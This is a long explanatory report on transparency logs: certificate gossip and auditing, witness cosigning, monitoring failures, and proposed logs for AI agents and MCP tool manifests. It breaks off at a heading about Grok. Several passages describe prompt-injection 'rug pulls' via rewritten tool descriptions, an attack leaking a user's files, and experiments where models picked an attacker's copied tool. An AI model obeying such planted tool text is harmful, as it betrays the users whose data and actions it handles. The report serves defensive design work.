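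To estimate how many people this could protect, Dahlberg and colleagues traced routes from about 3,500 networks to two logs over 20 days and weighted each network by the size of its address space. If the 32 most influential networks copied checkpoints, they would cover 31.6% of clients for Google's log and 58.1% for a log run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Coverage was lower for Google's log because Google has equipment close to users all over the world, so connections to it cross fewer networks. An attacker could do the same by renting equipment near a victim. Most routes stayed the same throughout the 20 days, so a client unprotected on one day would probably be unprotected the next.

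The need for unencrypted checkpoints is an even bigger problem for agents. Remote tool servers normally use encrypted connections, so a router couldn't read a checkpoint that arrived with a manifest.

### Why browsers didn't adopt gossip

SCT Feedback would have required website owners to install and run new software, a requirement Certificate Transparency had avoided. In *SoK*, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which at most 0.015% of domains had set up the web addresses SCT Feedback needs. They conclude that security can't depend on changes to every web server.

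*How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) explains why it was impractical for browsers to request inclusion proofs directly from each log rather than through websites. Users would have lost privacy, the logs couldn't have handled the traffic, and an honest log might not yet have added a new certificate.

Google tried to reduce the privacy problem by sending the requests through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. A user's DNS provider already knows which names the user looks up. But Meiklejohn and colleagues note that a browser might send the request hours later through a different provider. The request would also show that the user had visited the site, whereas browsers sometimes look up names in advance for links that nobody clicks. Google seems to have abandoned the idea.

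A browser with its own copy of every log wouldn't have to ask anyone else about a certificate. But in February 2022 the active logs held 5.8 billion certificates, and the digests alone would have taken up 185.6 gigabytes.

### What Chrome does instead

Chrome relies on SCT auditing, which checks whether logs have kept the promises in their SCTs. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the first version, in which the browser sends Google a sample of the SCTs and certificates it receives, and Google looks for them in its own copies of the logs. This resembles the Trusted Auditor Relationship, with Google as the auditor. Chrome introduced it in March 2021, only for people who had already agreed to share extra security data with Google.

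Google then wanted to include everyone who hadn't turned off Safe Browsing, its service for warning people about dangerous websites. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a design that reveals less to Google. It works roughly as follows:

1. On about one connection in 10,000, the browser picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random.
2. It stops there if the SCT is on a list of 1,024 popular ones that Google has already sent it.
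3. Otherwise, it sends Google the first part of the SCT's digest, which other SCTs share.
4. Google returns the remaining part of every digest it knows that begins the same way.
5. If the browser's own SCT isn't among them, the browser reports it to Google in full.

A browser can send at most three of these full reports in total. Chrome's developers gave the sampling rate and the limits in public answers to Ryan Lehmkuhl's questions (Lehmkuhl 2024, *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*). They expected most users to make few or no audits.

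At that rate, an attack on one person has about a 0.01% chance of triggering a lookup each time the browser samples. If 1,000 people each received the fraudulent certificate once, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one browser would check it. Joe DeBlasio, one of the developers, told Lehmkuhl that the system isn't effective against targeted attacks but works well for finding logs' mistakes. It has found certificates that log operators had promised to add but hadn't, including some missing from a log named Sabre 2025h1.

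Lehmkuhl also found a flaw in the privacy analysis. Partial digests are supposed to hide a person's SCT among many others, but over 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains. If Google takes this into account, it can often narrow the candidates to about two SCTs. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight but considered the harm small because the lookups are rare.

Meiklejohn and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google, acknowledge that the partial digest protects users only if Google honestly keeps a complete list. If Google left an entry out, the browser would treat the certificate as missing and report it in full, though the limit of three reports caps the damage. They reviewed many alternatives, including cryptographic methods that hide the request entirely, and found none that met all their requirements. For example, one proposal lets a browser prove that some certificate is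 missing without revealing which one, but then nobody could investigate the log's mistake.

Auditing also depends on the auditor's honesty. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that an attack goes undetected if the auditor who receives the fraudulent certificate ignores it. A log can still hide an entry when the auditor is honest, but the auditor can then hold the log's operator accountable. Only someone who receives SCTs from browsers can act as the auditor.

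Sampling would work badly for agent tools. Google receives reports from Chrome, but no company receives them from most MCP clients. A hostile manifest aimed at one company might also reach only a few people, so a sample could miss it.

### Checking a checkpoint before clients accept it

Gossip and auditing both begin after the client has accepted the entry, by which time an attacker may be able to stop them. Someone who controls the victim's only network can block every report, and a malicious software update can turn off the program that sends them. A tool manifest can't change the client's software by itself, but an agent with permission to edit files or settings might do so after reading malicious instructions. Dahlberg and colleagues accept that no after-the-fact gossip can protect an isolated client.

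Witness cosigning puts the check first. Before publishing a checkpoint, the log's operator asks several witnesses to add their own signatures, called cosignatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* outlines the process, which is short:

1. The operator sends the witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last one that witness signed.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and the proof.
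3. If both are valid, it signs the new checkpoint and saves it for next time.

The specification *tlog witness* requires a witness to store only the latest checkpoint it verified for each log, not a copy of the log, so one witness can serve many small logs with few resources.

Suppose a witness has signed Bob's checkpoint for eight entries. If the operator then submits Alice's, the witness will see a different root for the same size and refuse to sign it. The operator could still submit Alice's checkpoint to one witness and Bob's to another, so clients have to require cosignatures from more than one witness.

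### How many cosignatures are enough?

A client's developer chooses a list of N witnesses and requires cosignatures from at least M of them. To show two versions of the log, the operator needs M cosignatures on each, or 2M in total. Honest witnesses sign only one version, so at least 2M − N witnesses must be dishonest and sign both.

| Witnesses on the list (N) | Cosignatures required (M) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
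|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

Requiring a bare majority of witnesses works only if every witness is honest, no matter how many there are. A higher threshold is safer, but then a few offline witnesses can prevent the log from publishing anything its clients will accept.

The calculation also holds only if Bob applies the same rule as Alice. If his monitoring program accepts checkpoints without cosignatures, the operator can show Alice a version that the witnesses have cosigned and show Bob a different one that they haven't.

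### Why this suits offline checks

A tool server could deliver the cosigned checkpoint along with the manifest and its inclusion proof. The client would need the witnesses' public keys as well as the log's, but it would send no request that an attacker could block or that could reveal which tools a person uses.

Privacy would be a concern if clients had to ask about checkpoints. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how many certificates logs added between checkpoints and found a median of 385. For logs of certificates expiring in 2023, which were still receiving few certificates in late 2021, the median was only 1.75, so asking about one of their checkpoints would nearly identify the certificate involved. A log of tool manifests would probably also add few entries between checkpoints.

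The design in IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) also uses witnesses, with other parties cosigning the checkpoints of each certificate authority's log. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a copy of the log. The discussion *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* describes the cosigners as taking over the role of today's Certificate Transparency logs. Because every mirror has the same tree, monitors no longer have to download several logs with different contents.

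Chrome intends to enforce this rule from the test phase. In its announcement, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Chrome tells participants that one type of certificate will need cosignatures from mirrors and asks each participant to run a mirror that the others can use.

### The public witness network

Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains the company's certificate logs, developed OmniWitness, the first significant witness network. It covered Go's checksum database, Sigstore, and logs for Android and for computer firmware, among other logs. It also covered Sigsum, a log for signed digests. According to Sigsum's documentation, its designers made witness cosigning part of the log.

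The same team later built the ArmoredWitness, a small device that volunteers can plug in and leave running. Transparency.dev's post counts 15 of them with trusted custodians, but treats them as one "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates them all. A client that required 11 of the 15 would still depend mainly on one team at Google.

Other witnesses are at an earlier stage. As of April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and for staging, the last stage of testing, but was still preparing its production service. In late November 2026, IPng Networks, a network operator that runs certificate logs, had a testing witness and a staging witness. It had tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, but its production witness had no launch date. Geomys, which develops Sunlight, also has a staging witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs.

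These witnesses are not fully independent. IPng Networks uses OmniWitness, and the ArmoredWitness devices build on the same software, so one bug could cause all of them to sign a checkpoint they should refuse. Geomys runs its witness on the same machine as its production certificate logs, so an intruder on that machine might gain control of both. Google's witnesses add little protection for Go's log because Google also operates that log.

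Witnesses also protect only people whose software checks the cosignatures. Transparency.dev's post lists logs that had witnesses but no client that refuses a checkpoint without cosignatures. The `go` command, for instance, originally checked the log against the last tree it had saved, which would reveal a sudden change but not a split view that began with the developer's first download.

Witnesses don't read the log's entries either. In transparency.dev's example, a witness for a log of firmware can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. If everyone received the same log and it contained the hostile `get_weather` manifest, every honest witness would still cosign the checkpoint. Bob could then find the manifest, but he would have to search the log for it.

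## Who has to read the log, and what happens when nobody does?

A log helps against a bad entry only if somebody reads the entry in time, recognizes that it is bad and can get it blocked. For certificates, the natural reader is the domain's owner, who knows which certificates they ordered. Yet Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and offers a monitoring service, overlooked unauthorized certificates for one of its own best-known addresses for a year and a half. Tool manifests are harder to monitor, because the publisher who would normally check the entries may be the attacker.

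The jabber.ru case is an example of an unread log. According to Red Sift, which sells certificate monitoring, somebody (allegedly German law enforcement) obtained a certificate for this messaging service and used it to intercept traffic. The certificate was in the public logs, but nobody was checking them, so the interception went on longer than it otherwise would have.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

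Millions of devices use Cloudflare's DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1 to look up website names. Some use an encrypted connection, and the service then proves its identity with a certificate for the numeric address. Anyone who had a false certificate for that address and could intercept a person's traffic might be able to read these lookups or change the answers.

Fina, a Croatian financial agency that also runs a certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the full timeline. Fina said its staff had entered the address by mistake during internal tests. The certificates also listed domain names such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered. Fina revoked several within minutes, but one from 24 May 2025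 remained valid for more than three months.

Outsiders found the certificates, and on 1 September 2025 somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a technology forum. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security researchers, but its staff misjudged both. The right team noticed only on 3 September, when a report appeared on a public Certificate Transparency mailing list, and declared an incident about an hour later. That day, Youfu Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) gave a Mozilla mailing list the details of three certificates that were still valid.

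Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing them:

1. Its monitoring system didn't send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses.
2. It hadn't set up enough filtering, and it had too many names and certificates for people to review by hand.
3. Because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but most software that looks up domain names doesn't check whether a certificate was logged, so the certificates would have worked in that software even if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare said it was working on adding these checks.

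Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did, which exposed Windows programs that rely on its list of certificate authorities, including Edge. An EU list of trusted providers also included Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it can't see an interception that happens close to the user. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

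Cloudflare couldn't revoke the certificates itself. It contacted Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 UTC on 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours later, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

Within about a day and a half of Zhang's report, people reading Fina's entries had also found an erroneous certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others for private network addresses or for names containing spaces. Miroslav Perincic, in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, later reported on Fina's behalf that its internal checks had sampled customers' certificates but not test certificates. Fina also hadn't been running software to check certificates for errors before issuing them. At the request of Croatia's supervisory body, it hired an auditor it had never used before, who delivered a report in February 2026. Fina also changed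 its rules on test certificates and trained its staff.

These readers needed no inside knowledge, because 1.1.1.1 is a well-known address and a domain name can't contain a space. But a false certificate for an ordinary company's website could look normal to everyone except the company.

### Why people stopped reading the alerts

Cloudflare's customers also had trouble with noisy alerts. Since 2019 its monitoring service had emailed them whenever a certificate for one of their domains appeared in a log. Many of these emails were about routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered, sometimes every 60 days. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, quote a customer who had turned the alerts off for all their sites: "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Renewals will become more frequent, because the industry has agreed to cut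 the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days by 2029.

Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) announced a redesign on 13 August, by which time the service covered more than 650,000 domains. It now leaves out the certificates that Cloudflare ordered itself:

1. Cloudflare creates a new pair of keys for each certificate and stores a digest of the public key before it orders the certificate.
2. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system computes the digest of its public key.
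3. If Cloudflare has stored the same digest, it sends no alert. Otherwise, it emails the customer.

Cloudflare couldn't use a digest of the certificate's contents for this, because the precertificate can appear in the log before Cloudflare receives the final certificate. The public key is the same in both, and Cloudflare knows it from the start.

The filter depends on Cloudflare's private record of what it ordered. A tool's publisher could do the same by keeping a list of its own releases and getting alerts only for entries it didn't make, such as one that a thief signed with a stolen key. Users have no such list, and they can't safely ignore the changes the publisher intended, because in a rug pull the publisher intends the harmful change too.

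### Do monitoring services find every certificate?

Most domain owners can't practically read the certificate logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) calculated that a monitor in 2018 had to download at least 28 gigabytes of new entries a day. By 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million new records a day. Owners therefore rely on services that read the logs and let people search for a domain's certificates.

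Li and colleagues tested five of these services. In October 2018 they asked each for every unexpired certificate for the 1,000 most popular websites, and in January 2019 they repeated this for 5,000 less popular ones. Nobody has a complete list to check the answers against, so they combined the results from all five services and counted the certificates each one lacked. This count leaves out any certificate that all five missed.

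None of the services found every certificate. They did much better on less popular websites, which have fewer certificates. For sites ranked between 500,000 and one million, the services missed 0.2% to 6.7%.

The newer study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* by Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), shares several authors with the first and uses data from early 2020. Every day for 52 days, Sun and colleagues searched six services for certificates of about 4,000 websites, which let them distinguish certificates that a service sometimes failed to return from those it never returned.

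| Service | Missed in October 2018 (1,000 most popular sites) | Missed at least once in the 2020 trial | Never returned in the 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The 2018 figures probably make SSLMate look worse than it was. Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate and runs Source Spotter, criticized a later version of the 2019 study in a discussion started by Kimura (2023), *Reliability of Monitors*. He wrote that the researchers had at first read only the first page of multi-page results and had counted certificates that browsers wouldn't accept. They had corrected some of this, but he said they never gave him an example of a valid certificate that was missing. Ayer has an obvious interest, but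 the 2020 trial supports him, since SSLMate returned every certificate at least once during it. Most of its gaps came from searches that ended in an error message, so a user would have known that something was wrong.

Ayer's objections don't explain Facebook's results. In a separate test in January 2019, Li and colleagues obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew what each service should return. Four services returned every certificate within eight hours of its submission to the logs. Facebook's service still lacked 21 of them in early February.

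Some of the faults could have helped an attacker. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from the search by mixing capital and small letters in the domain name. The search also returned at most 5,000 results. The services may well have fixed many of these faults since 2020, and Google has suspended its service.

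Delays matter too, because an attacker may need a certificate for only a few hours. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) found that, for most logs, the median delay before Censys picked up a newly published certificate was short. But in the 2020 trial, some certificates took up to 15 days to appear in Censys and up to 6 days in crt.sh.

Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers" that would regularly compare the services' answers. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* analyzes a version of Certificate Transparency in which a domain owner could detect that a monitoring service had failed to raise an alarm. A participant in Kimura's discussion suggested the simpler remedy of paying for a service whose contract promises complete results.

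### Who would read a log of tool manifests?

A domain owner checking a certificate log only has to spot a certificate they didn't order. In a rug pull, the publisher has no reason to report the change, so somebody else has to read the new text and decide whether it is harmful.

The amount of reading looks manageable, though judging each change is harder. At the rate Bharti measured, roughly 700 servers in the official MCP registry would change their description each month, or 24 a day. A log of tool manifests would probably have more changes, but even a hundred times as many would be far fewer than the 15 million daily records in the certificate logs.

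Users have an obvious reason to read the log, because they bear the harm, but evidence on approval fatigue suggests most would soon stop. Companies that already review each change, as DataStax does, are better placed to read it, and a shared log would let others benefit from their reading. But a server with only a few small customers might still have no careful reader.

The makers of agent clients could read the log on behalf of all their users. Their closest equivalents on the web are root programs, the teams at browser and operating-system companies that decide which certificate authorities to trust. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* examined 1,690 cases of authorities breaking the rules from 2014 to 2025. Root programs found 52% of them, automated tools run by outsiders found 14%, and the authorities themselves found 9%. Many of these cases involved faulty procedures, not false certificates,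 so the figures don't measure how well people read the logs, but they do suggest that organizations with the power to exclude an offender do much of the checking. A client maker that found a hostile manifest could block it for its own users immediately, whereas a researcher would have to persuade somebody else to act, as Cloudflare did with Fina's certificates.

The official registry could also read manifests for everyone, but it would first have to start collecting them. This would work only if clients refused unlogged text, since a hostile operator could otherwise send the registry a harmless copy and give clients a different one.

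Security companies and independent researchers already do this kind of checking for software, and AI scanners like the one Socket uses can also read tool descriptions. The Agent Name Service, a directory for agents, assigns some of the checking to an integrity monitor. Automation avoids the fatigue people get from reviewing routine changes, but an attacker can test a description against a public scanner before logging it.

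Red Sift argues that even an unmonitored log deters attackers, because the evidence is permanent and they can't be sure nobody is watching. That is plausible for a certificate authority, which can lose its whole business if browsers stop trusting it. It is less convincing for someone who publishes a tool under a new name and can abandon the name after the attack.

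## Which public logs for agents and their tools have been proposed or built?

GoDaddy, the domain registrar, runs a public log of AI agents. It records who registered each agent and can include a digest of the agent's metadata, but it doesn't contain the text of the tool manifests that a model reads. The closest to that is a plan for Assay, a security program for MCP, to log a digest of each signed manifest. Two other designs log changes in an agent's status or the tool calls it makes. None of the four would let an outsider read the old and new versions of a tool description.

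### How an agent registers with the Agent Name Service

GoDaddy's log is part of the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties each agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft from April, specifies the current design. Courtney works for GoDaddy, and two co-authors, Narajala and Habler, also wrote ETDI, the proposal for signed tool definitions. The draft expired on 15 October 2026, apparently without a successor.

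Suppose a company wants to register version 1.5.0 of a customer support agent at `support.example.com`. The process has five steps:

1. The company sends a registrar the domain name, the version number, at least one address where other software can reach the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. It can add metadata describing what the agent does.
2. The registrar checks that the company controls the domain, for instance by asking it to publish a particular value in the domain's DNS records.
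3. The registrar obtains an ordinary certificate for the domain and an identity certificate for this version of the agent.
4. It computes a digest of the metadata, if there is any, and has a signed entry added to the log.
5. The company receives the certificates and publishes several DNS records, one of which points to the log entry.

Whenever the company changes the agent's software or capabilities, it must register again under a new version number, but nothing forces it to. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. If the supplier doesn't register the change, the log will still show the audited version. ANS proves only which version the supplier declared, and the draft leaves checks on the running software to future work.

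The other example is an impostor who sets up a domain that resembles a supplier's and asks for payment. Basic registration doesn't stop this either, because the impostor controls the lookalike domain and can register an agent there. To prevent this, a client would have to require the optional evidence of an organization's legal identity. The real supplier can at least check the public log for such domains.

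### Why ANS could miss a rewritten tool description

The metadata digest is the part of ANS most relevant to tool manifests. It is optional in the draft, although GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes it as a normal part of registering with the company's own service. The agent's operator can also publish a matching file, called a trust card, at a fixed address on its domain. An integrity monitor then makes three checks:

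- The agent's DNS records exist and have valid signatures.
- The trust card's digest matches the one in the log.
- The digest of each schema file matches the one in the trust card.

The monitor should detect a DNS change within 24 hours. If it finds a mismatch, it publishes a signed report, but it can't remove the agent. The registrar has to wait for reports from more than one monitor and repeat the check itself. If the registrar confirms the problem, it adds a suppression entry to the log, and directories that follow the log stop listing the agent. This prevents a single malicious monitor from getting an honest agent delisted, but adds some delay.

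None of these checks covers the tool list that an MCP server sends to its clients. The operator of `get_weather` could rewrite the description in the `tools/list` reply, leave the trust card and schema files untouched, and still pass all three checks. The trust card might not contain the description at all. In the draft's example, the card's entry for an order-lookup function has an identifier, a name and two tags, but no description for a model to read.

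An operator could also follow the rules and register a new version with hostile metadata. Everyone could then see that the digest had changed. But the log doesn't store the metadata, so anyone comparing the two versions would have to find a copy of the old one elsewhere.

### Three levels of checking

Courtney and colleagues define three levels at which a client can verify an agent:

- **Bronze:** The client checks the agent's ordinary certificate, as a browser would.
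- **Silver:** It also checks that the certificate matches a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records.
- **Gold:** It also checks the log.

Each client chooses its own level, so ANS has no equivalent of Chrome's refusal to accept unlogged certificates. Under the draft, a client that wants Gold but can't reach the log falls back to Silver and records the downgrade, whereas the `go` command would stop in the same situation.

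An operator can avoid the downgrade by including a receipt in the trust card, which lets the client check inclusion offline. But a receipt shows only that the agent's registration entered the log at some point, so a client that relies on the receipt alone won't detect a later suppression entry.

### Anchoring the log to a ledger

The main protection against a dishonest log operator is a distributed ledger, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. The operator publishes the log's root digests to the ledger in a format called HCS-27, and the ledger dates each one. After that, the operator can't remove or backdate the entries a digest covers without contradicting the digest.

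This could also expose a split view. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob had different roots for a log of eight entries. If both compared their checkpoints with the ledger, either one of them would find a mismatch or they would see two contradictory roots. But the draft's five-step procedure for clients that need high assurance covers the DNS record, the registrar's signature, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint's signature and the agent's current status, not the ledger. Alice's hostile checkpoint would pass because the log's operator signed it. The design doesn't use witnesses either.

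Courtney and colleagues argue that if one part of the system is broken into, the other parts can detect it, because each part checks the others' signatures. They acknowledge that detection fails if the registrar and the log's operator collude, and that one organization may fill both roles. GoDaddy fills both roles in its own service, and its certificate authority also issues many of the agents' ordinary certificates.

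The draft offers the ledger as the primary remedy for this, but logging an entry doesn't verify that it is true. A dishonest organization acting as both registrar and log operator could register an agent under Bob's domain, log it properly and publish the new root. Every proof would succeed, and the ledger would only preserve evidence that Bob could find. Clients look for the log entry through Bob's DNS records, which gives him some protection, but less if GoDaddy also manages those records. A better remedy would be for one organization to register the agent and another to run the log. The draft allows this, but leaves a network of independent registrars to future work.

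### Is anyone using ANS?

As of September 2026, anyone can search GoDaddy's registry for agents and inspect its log. GoDaddy doesn't say how many agents are registered, so it's hard to tell how much the service matters in practice. The company also promises to end uncertainty about what an agent "actually does". That goes well beyond the draft, in which the registrar establishes who controls an agent but doesn't judge its behavior.

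GoDaddy reports that its engineers built the system in a few months, mainly by reusing the company's certificate and DNS services. The log follows the RFC 6962 design. A separate key service signs its checkpoints, which adds about 20 milliseconds per signature. Other organizations can run their own registry, log and offline verifier using the open-source version, which Ecosyste.ms dates to May 2026.

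### AGTP-LOG

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) specifies a log for it. It is an individual Internet-Draft from May and expired on 27 November 2026.

Each agent starts with a signed document, the Agent Genesis, which the organization managing the agent (the "governance platform") issues once and never replaces. The document's digest becomes the agent's permanent identifier. The log must accept entries recording that the platform has created, suspended, reinstated, deprecated or revoked an agent. Platforms may add other kinds of entry, but the draft doesn't define one for changes to an agent's tools or instructions. A platform could therefore replace an agent's system prompt without adding anything to the log.

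Every entry records the event, the agent, the platform and the time, and carries the platform's signature. The log returns a receipt with the entry's position and digest, an inclusion proof, and the checkpoint used to verify it. Anyone who knows the agent's identifier and the log's address can fetch the receipt, but must request the entry separately. If an agent's identity depends on the log, clients must check the proof before giving the agent any authority.

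The procedure for creating an agent is circular and can't be followed as written. The platform must first log the Agent Genesis under the agent's identifier, then add the receipt to the document, and then compute the identifier from the completed document. Adding the receipt changes the document's digest, so the final identifier can't match the one in the log.

Hood argues that the log is stronger than ordinary audit records because the platform signs the entries, so a misbehaving agent can't forge or omit any. That is true, but it helps little against a rug pull, where the suspect is the operator rather than the agent. The platform writes and signs the entries and runs the log, and nobody else may submit an entry. Hood acknowledges that an attacker who took over the platform could invent agents, refuse valid entries, backdate entries, or show different histories to different people.

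The draft leaves the detailed rules for monitors and witnesses to a later version. Until then, a platform may invite a witness to sign its checkpoints, but clients have no standard way to check those signatures.

A platform can also avoid using the log. In the main AGTP draft from June, Hood (2026) recognizes three equivalent ways to verify an agent, including proving control of a domain name. The log draft names no AGTP log in operation.

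### Logs of what agents did

Despite its title, *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to an audit log than to a log of tool manifests. Its "manifest" describes a single tool call that the model requests. An audit log records what an agent did, whereas a log of tool manifests would record what text the agent could have received.

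In one example, a user asks for suspicious activity in a log of financial transactions. The manifest for the call contains a request number, the task, the tool's identifier, permission to read and analyze, the policy that applies, and a timestamp. The system then works as follows:

1. It checks the manifest against the policy and rejects it if it is out of date.
2. It signs the manifest with a key that the model can't access.
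3. It verifies the signature and adds the manifest to a log.
4. It runs the tool and exports a short record for auditors.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested this system with up to 50,000 manifests and three language models. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of the expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests. They also switched off one component at a time. The log was useful mainly for reconstructing events afterwards. Without it, the completeness of the audit records fell from 99.5% to 42.3%, while the share of invalid requests that got through rose only from 0.8% to 1.9%.

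These results call for caution because the workloads were synthetic and the setup table still contains placeholders such as "Specify actual value", so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. The system's verification success rate was only about 80% at every workload size, partly because of delays in propagating key revocations. The paper also describes its log as both a Merkle tree and a hash chain, but only a Merkle tree would provide the promised short proofs.

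The design treats malicious verification servers, compromised auditors and insiders as out of scope, and it has no defense against split views. A company could use such a log to check its own agents, but outsiders would have to trust the company. The system also would not catch a rug pull directly, because the manifest of a call identifies the tool but does not include its description. If a hostile description persuaded the model to make a call that the policy allowed, the system would still sign and log that call.

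Companies usually have good reason to keep audit logs private, because the logs can contain users' requests and other sensitive data. Zhang's log of agents' actions on a personal computer is one example. AGTP servers also keep a signed record of lifecycle events for each agent they host. Hood separates these records from the public log because each server's operator controls its own. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. It doesn't mention cryptography, so Hood overstates the law in saying that it requires records with cryptographically verifiable provenance.

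The two kinds of log could complement each other. In Invariant Labs' first attack on Cursor, an audit log would have recorded the call that leaked the user's files, and a manifest log could have recorded the tool description that caused that call. The recorded description would help warn other users of the tool.

### Assay's plan to use Rekor

Assay can already pin MCP tools by digest, and its free version lets publishers sign tool manifests with their own keys. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design document from January, proposes adding signing through Sigstore. A publisher would sign the tool's name, description and input schema in canonical form, and Rekor, Sigstore's public log, would record the signature and the manifest's digest. The tool manifest would include the signature, the certificate and a reference to the log entry.

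Under Assay's *ADR-012* (2026), the client would fetch a tool's entry, check that it is in the log, and confirm that the entry's digest, signature and certificate match the tool's. This is the only one of the four designs aimed directly at the manifest a model reads. Bob could also get an alert if someone took over his account and signed a hostile version of `get_weather`.

Assay's plan has several gaps. Rekor would hold only the digest, so a monitor could see that Bob had signed a new description but couldn't read it there. Clients would require a log entry only if their company's policy did. A company could also use a private copy of Rekor, which outsiders couldn't inspect. Assay lists "distributed witnesses" among the benefits, but the plan has no step for checking a witness's signature. The client would only check that each new checkpoint extends the last one it saved.

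The sample code for inclusion proofs is also wrong, though it is only a sketch in a planning document. It leaves out the prefix bytes and uses the last binary digit of the entry's number at every level of the tree, so it would reject genuine proofs.

As of March 2026 the Rekor integration was still a proposal, and Assay intended it only for the enterprise version.

| | ANS | AGTP-LOG | Jamshidi and colleagues | Assay |
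|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the log? | Registrations and changes of status, with an optional digest of metadata | Creation of agents and changes of status | Accepted tool calls | Digests and signatures of tool manifests |
| Who runs the log? | GoDaddy; others may run their own | The platform that manages the agent | Not specified | Sigstore, or a company with a private copy |
| Who must check it? | Clients that choose Gold, and monitors | Clients, if the agent's identity depends on the log | Auditors | Clients whose policy requires it |
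| What about split views? | Roots go on a ledger, but clients aren't told to check it | Full rules for witnesses and monitors left for later | Not covered | Clients compare checkpoints over time, without witnesses |
| Is it in use? | Yes, on an unknown scale | No running log named | Only in experiments | Still a proposal in March 2026 |

### Copied tools and the MCP registry

A log entry for a manifest also has to show whose tool it describes. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five language models to a trusted server and an attacker's server. The trusted server had a tool for fetching and storing a dataset. They varied the name, description and input schema of the attacker's tool in twelve combinations and tested each model 50 times on each combination.

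The attack worked best when the attacker copied the name and description and used a compatible schema. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 then chose the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the requests stressed the intended provider or the trusted destination. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 84% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it only 6% of the time and otherwise asked for clarification. When the schema didn't fit the task, no model chose the attacker's tool.

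The attack sometimes worked without a copied name. When the attacker's tool had an unrelated name, a compatible schema and a description that presented it as officially approved, DeepSeek V3 still selected it 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. The experiment used only one kind of task, so the rates could be quite different for other tools.

If an attacker copied a manifest exactly, the copy would have the same digest as the original. A client that only looked up the digest would find the genuine entry in the log and accept the attacker's tool. The client would also have to check that the entry belongs to the server it is connected to. ANS could help because it ties an agent to a domain. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest signed manifests, stable identifiers tied to the provider, schema digests and enforcement by the client, but they don't propose a log.

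Entries in the official MCP registry don't currently include tool definitions, so even a perfect history of those entries wouldn't show that a tool description had been rewritten.

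## Can outsiders check the instructions that AI developers give their own models?

Outsiders can't check the instructions that developers give the models in most AI products. A client receives every tool manifest and can at least compute its digest, but a system prompt usually stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts, though readers have to trust that the models receive the same text. For some of WhatsApp's AI features, the user's phone checks that an outside company has logged a digest of the prompt, but Meta keeps the prompt private.

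A system prompt can set a chatbot's tone, list subjects to avoid and describe how to use its tools. The developer can rewrite it without retraining the model, and the new text can affect everyone who uses the product. Users see only the answers. Many won't notice if the answers change, and those who do can't tell whether the developer edited the prompt or replaced the model.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

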